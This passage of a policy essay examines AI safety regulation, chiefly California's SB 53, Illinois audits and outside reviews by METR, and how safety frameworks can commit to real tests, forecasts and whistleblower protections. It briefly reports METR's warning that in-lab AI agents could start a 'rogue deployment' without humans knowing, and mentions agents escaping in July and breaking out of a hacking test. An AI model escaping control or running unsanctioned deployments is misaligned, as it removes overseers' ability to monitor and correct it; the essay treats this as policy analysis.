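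A statutory audit requirement would probably attract more people to auditing. Waiting until there are enough auditors is less likely to work, because few people will train to do audits that no law requires. Illinois has given the industry until 2028 to prepare.

### Keeping secrets and keeping independence

Even people who care only about safety have some reason to accept Anthropic's argument for its redactions, because a careless rival could use leaked details of how the company speeds up research. Each additional person with access also increases the risk of theft. Having reviewers work on the company's premises and computers reduces that risk.

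The public doesn't need to see every figure to benefit from a review, but somebody other than the company and its chosen reviewer should see them all. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full assessment. A regulator could instead send a second assessor to read the unredacted version and report whether it supports the published conclusion, like the re-checks in Gujarat. Anthropic's June framework would have evaluators judge whether a company's redactions are appropriate and how much they matter. It would also leave evaluators largely free to publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how the company treated them.

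METR has so far shown little sign of capture. It accepted no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment and has published several conclusions unfavorable to the company. But it can work at Anthropic only with the company's permission. OpenAI persuaded METR and Redwood Research not to examine OpenAI's own failures in the July breach, and reviewers who refused such terms might have been given no access. A legal right of access, like the one Illinois will give its auditors, would make it harder for companies to negotiate limits on what reviewers examine.

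Auditing could still become another box to check. Illinois's auditors will mainly establish whether a company followed its own framework, so they could accurately certify that it had carried out a weak plan. In California, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described a version of SB 813 in which a state commission would have written the safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise for so many industries, and pointed to established standards bodies, which develop standards over many years. The signed law has no commission, and verification organizations will propose their own methods instead. They can update these methods quickly, but a verifier that wants clients has a reason to propose tests that clients will pass.

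Even an honest and well-informed check achieves little if nobody has to respond to it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, which drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without humans knowing. METR gave this warning before OpenAI's agents escaped in July, and no law obliged any of the four companies to respond to it.

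## What makes a safety document hard to fill in without doing the work?

An auditor can only check a company against commitments it has made. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company tests whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies safeguards "based on the results". Three hypothetical developers might meet that requirement as follows for the risk that a model helps an untrained person make a chemical weapon.

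An empty answer:

> We take catastrophic risk extremely seriously. We evaluate our models for dangerous capabilities using a range of rigorous methods and apply mitigations proportionate to the risks we identify. We review our approach regularly as the science develops.

A thorough answer that decides nothing:

> Before each release, 60 volunteers without chemistry training plan how to make a toxic agent, half of them with the model and half with only a search engine. Six chemists grade the plans and spend a week questioning the model themselves. Senior staff review the results and decide which mitigations are appropriate.

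A committed answer:

> We will not release a model until we have run the same volunteer exercise on it. If volunteers using the model get at least 10 percentage points more of the steps right than volunteers without it, we will also hold the release until an outside team has spent 100 hours attacking our filters and failed in at least 95 percent of its attempts.

All three could probably pass. The Attorney General might argue that the empty answer describes nothing, but the statute doesn't specify how much detail is enough. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed the level of detail among the choices California has to make.

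The thorough answer involves real work by chemists, but the company could still release the model the same day it gets an alarming result. Only the committed answer includes a promise about what the company will do after a bad result. It also carries the most legal risk, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

### A result that triggers an action

The committed answer fixes the test, the score and the consequence before anyone knows the result. Without its last sentence, the easiest way to avoid a bad result would be to skip the exercise.

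The evidence for such triggers in AI comes from a few cases, such as xAI's limit on lying and OpenAI's threshold for hacking, and none of them shows that triggers reduce harm.

The main drawback is pressure on the people doing the measuring. If a 10-point gap blocks a launch, somebody will ask whether two of the volunteers were really untrained. Holden Karnofsky defended Anthropic's softer policy partly for this reason. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the British AI policy institute GovAI, also concluded that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, but warned that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

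Attaching smaller consequences to lower scores would relieve some of this pressure. For example, a gap of 5 points might require repeating the exercise with more volunteers and an outside chemist, and only a gap of 10 would delay the launch.

The numbers also go out of date. Search engines now write AI answers, so the volunteers without the model will do better every year, and the gap between the groups could stay small even as both become dangerous. The 10-point threshold therefore belongs in a framework, which the company can revise, rather than in a statute.

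### Forecasts that somebody can score

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped oversee the estimate, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

AI companies use similar language. OpenAI correctly forecast that its models would soon reach its High rating for hacking, but a forecast of "soon" would have been hard to prove wrong.

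A forecast is easier to judge if it gives a probability and a date. The usual measure is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a developer gives a 10 percent chance that someone will publish a working way past its filters within six months, the forecast scores 0.01 if nobody does and 0.81 if somebody does.

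One bad score proves little, because events with a 10 percent chance do happen. But if the company gave a 10 percent chance to each of twenty unrelated events and eight happened, the probability of that result would be below one in a thousand if its forecasts were accurate. Readers could use that record to judge how far to trust the company's next estimate.

In forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, short training made people roughly a tenth more accurate. Those forecasters had no product to sell, but a company choosing its own questions would pick ones it could hardly get wrong, so someone else should choose them. The questions would also have to be about warning signs, such as broken filters or escaped agents, because catastrophes are too rare to score forecasts against.

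### Failed tests and changes of mind

Suppose a model's true effect on the volunteers is exactly at the 10-point limit. Each run of the exercise then has about an even chance of coming out below the limit. A company that runs it three times and reports the best result will pass about seven times in eight.

SB 53 requires a company to summarize its assessments, but the company could argue that the two failed runs were only rehearsals. The company also has no general duty to announce that it has changed its mind about a model it already sells.

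Medicine has the best evidence on this problem. Erick Turner and colleagues compared the antidepressant trials drug companies had registered with the FDA with those published in medical journals. Of the 38 trials the FDA judged positive, 37 were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive.

Requiring researchers to declare their main outcome in advance seems to help. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large government-funded trials of heart treatments. Before 2000, when researchers began registering their trials publicly, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterward. Some of that drop may have other causes, such as better ordinary care for patients in the comparison groups.

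An AI developer could similarly state, before testing starts, which test will count and how many times it will run it. Requiring developers to report every failed test would be much worse, because engineers run thousands of informal tests and the important failures would be lost among them. Those failures may also be unsafe to publish, since describing how a filter failed could help an attacker.

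### A person who signs

After the Enron accounting scandal, Congress required chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' accounts, and made knowingly false certification punishable by prison. Studies reached conflicting results on whether investors trusted the certified accounts more. Many executives responded by having their subordinates sign similar statements first, which spread the paperwork down the company.

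The evidence from psychology is even weaker. A well-known 2012 paper reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top. Larger experiments did not reproduce the result, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after critics showed that some of the data looked fabricated.

A signature also doesn't prove that the signatory read anything. QinetiQ signed off the Nimrod safety case without reading any of the reports behind it. There is better evidence for making someone responsible for results over time than for requiring a signature, and it comes from the 708-workplace study of diversity programs. SB 53 requires companies to describe their internal governance but doesn't require anyone to sign.

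People would find it harder to sign a safety document automatically if they had to explain which result was the most worrying and why it didn't justify a delay. Their signatures would still mean little unless they could delay the launch.

### Shorter documents and fewer of them

The safety researcher Drew Rae and colleagues coined the term "safety clutter" in 2018 for procedures, documents and activities that exist in the name of safety but don't make the work itself safer. In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, a talk to Australian employers, Provan (2020) said that clutter can increase risk by worsening people's attitudes to safety.

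Safety clutter tends to grow through what myosh, a safety-software company, calls a "ratchet effect" in its article *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*. Many events prompt a company to add safety work, and few prompt it to remove any. An accident may lead to a new form, but a year without accidents seldom leads a company to drop one. Lingard, in *What is safety clutter, really?*, found that construction firms were reluctant to cut back even though they worried about bloated systems. A manager who removes a form gets little credit for the hours saved and most of the blame if somebody is hurt the next month.

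Page limits deal with part of this. Energy-related environmental impact statements got shorter, at least outside the appendices, after Congress set page limits. But a limit wouldn't improve the empty answer, which is already the shortest of the three.

SB 53 gives nobody the job of proposing which duties to remove. California's Department of Technology must review the act's definitions every year, but not whether the quarterly summaries or any other document are worth the effort. An expiry date for the whole law would be a crude substitute. It would be more precise to check what each document had changed in the past two years, and drop it if nobody could name anything. Emergency procedures would need an exemption, because a shutdown plan may be a company's most valuable document even if nobody has used it. Research on unnecessary safety procedures and paperwork mostly describes the problem,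 and there is little evidence on whether accidents rise or fall when companies remove them.

### Honesty and the lawyers

A developer that publishes triggers, forecasts and failed tests gives its critics a lot to quote. SB 53's ban on misleading statements should deter lies, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California’s New AI Law, Does* pointed out that the ban also gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. Large developers have to publish something, but they can give answers without specifics.

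Legislators softened the ban late in the process by adding the good-faith exemption, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A statement must also be reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere but careless one can still break the law. A developer that tested its filters properly and reported a 10 percent chance of failure should be exempt if the filters fail.

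SB 53's good-faith exemption covers only statements. The act also penalizes a developer that breaks its own framework, with no exception for good faith, although the fine depends on the severity of the violation. A developer that made a commitment in its framework could therefore be fined for an honest slip, while one whose forecast turned out wrong probably would not be. This gives a company's lawyers much less reason to cut its doubts and forecasts than to cut its promises.

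Other laws may not contain the same exemption. In its November lawsuit under older statutes, the California Attorney General points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable, and a company's own warnings help show that. Excluding such warnings from lawsuits would encourage candor, but it would also protect a company that published a warning and then ignored it.

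### Public, confidential and protected reports

Companies can report to the public or confidentially to officials, and their employees can report under legal protection. Anyone can criticize a public report, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's, but the company's lawyers will have edited it expecting criticism.

Confidential reports should allow more candor. Under SB 53, the state's emergency services office must restrict companies' summaries of internal risk to staff with a specific need to see them. But the act doesn't prevent the state from using a confidential report as evidence against the company that filed it, so companies still have a reason to write guardedly. Outsiders also can't see whether the reports are empty.

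American aviation goes further by offering protection from punishment. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation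 during the previous five years.

NASA has received more than two million reports, which is good evidence that protecting people gets them to report. Flying became much safer over the same period, but aircraft, radar and training improved too, so nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

The scheme would be harder to run for frontier AI. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides them among hundreds of thousands of others, but a report of several hundred agents breaking out of a hacking test could come from only a few companies. If a company received the same waiver, it could also escape punishment for a dangerous practice by filing a form.

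The protection would suit individual employees better. An engineer who accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet should be able to say so without losing their job. SB 53 provides part of this protection. Large developers must give some employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, update them monthly on any investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. The act forbids punishing those employees for making a protected report, but the company could still argue that it was punishing the engineer for the mistake.

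### Who can blow the whistle

Nobody routinely checks compliance with SB 53, so the state depends partly on insiders to report violations, and insiders have had good reason to keep quiet. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) attributes OpenAI's decision to back down to press coverage, not the law.

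Critics disagree about how much SB 53 improved matters. The nonprofit newsroom San Francisco Public Press reported that last-minute amendments in September 2025 removed contractors, board members and most employees from its whistleblower protections. It also concluded that the law protects people only after harm has occurred, unless they correctly predict a catastrophe. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, interprets the limits similarly and expects long lawsuits over them.

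*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, reads the act more generously and fits the text better. An older California law, which the act leaves in place, protects from retaliation any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to the authorities. Employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk" of critical safety incidents are also protected when they report a serious danger, even if the company has broken no law. They need reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but don't have to wait for injuries or predict the outcome correctly.

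The critics are right about other gaps. The danger has to meet the act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. Contractors get no protection, although companies often hire them to test models. Nobody knows how many employees belong to the smaller group, so an engineer may not find out whether they do until a judge decides. The state's fine for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, but the employee can also sue, and LawAI expects the threat of a lawsuit to matter more.

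Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower wording as a balance between public safety and the companies' trade secrets. The act protects reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities and inside the company, but not disclosures to the press, which weakens the concern about trade secrets.

The three answers show how a framework's wording affects which employees can safely report a danger. Suppose volunteers using a new model do 15 points better than the others, and the company releases it anyway without testing its filters. At the company with the committed answer, the release breaches the framework, and any employee who reports it is protected. At the company with the thorough answer, the release may be legal, so only someone in the smaller group could safely report the danger, and only by arguing that it met the catastrophic threshold. A vague framework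 therefore protects fewer witnesses and contains fewer promises that a company can be punished for breaking.

A federal law could remove that difference. Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed protecting AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical language, which also covers contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal employees have had a similar standard for decades and that courts haven't required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up.

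### The choices compared

| Choice | What it resists | What it risks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result that triggers an action | Box-checking | Pressure to find a safe result; ossification if the number is in a statute | A few AI cases |
| Scored forecasts | Vague reassurance | Easy questions | Good that training helps forecasters; none from company reports |
| Tests declared in advance, with every run reported | Hiding bad results | Too many trivial reports; help for attackers | Good in medicine; none yet in AI |
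| A named signatory | Nobody being responsible | More defensive paperwork | Weak for signatures; better for lasting responsibility |
| Page limits | Padding | Longer appendices | Some on length; none on safety |
| Removing unused duties | Ossification and clutter | Losing a rarely used protection | Mostly descriptive |
| Good-faith exemption | Vagueness out of fear | Excuses for careless statements | Untested |
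| Protected reporting | Concealment inside the company | Leaked trade secrets | Good that people report more; weak that accidents fall |
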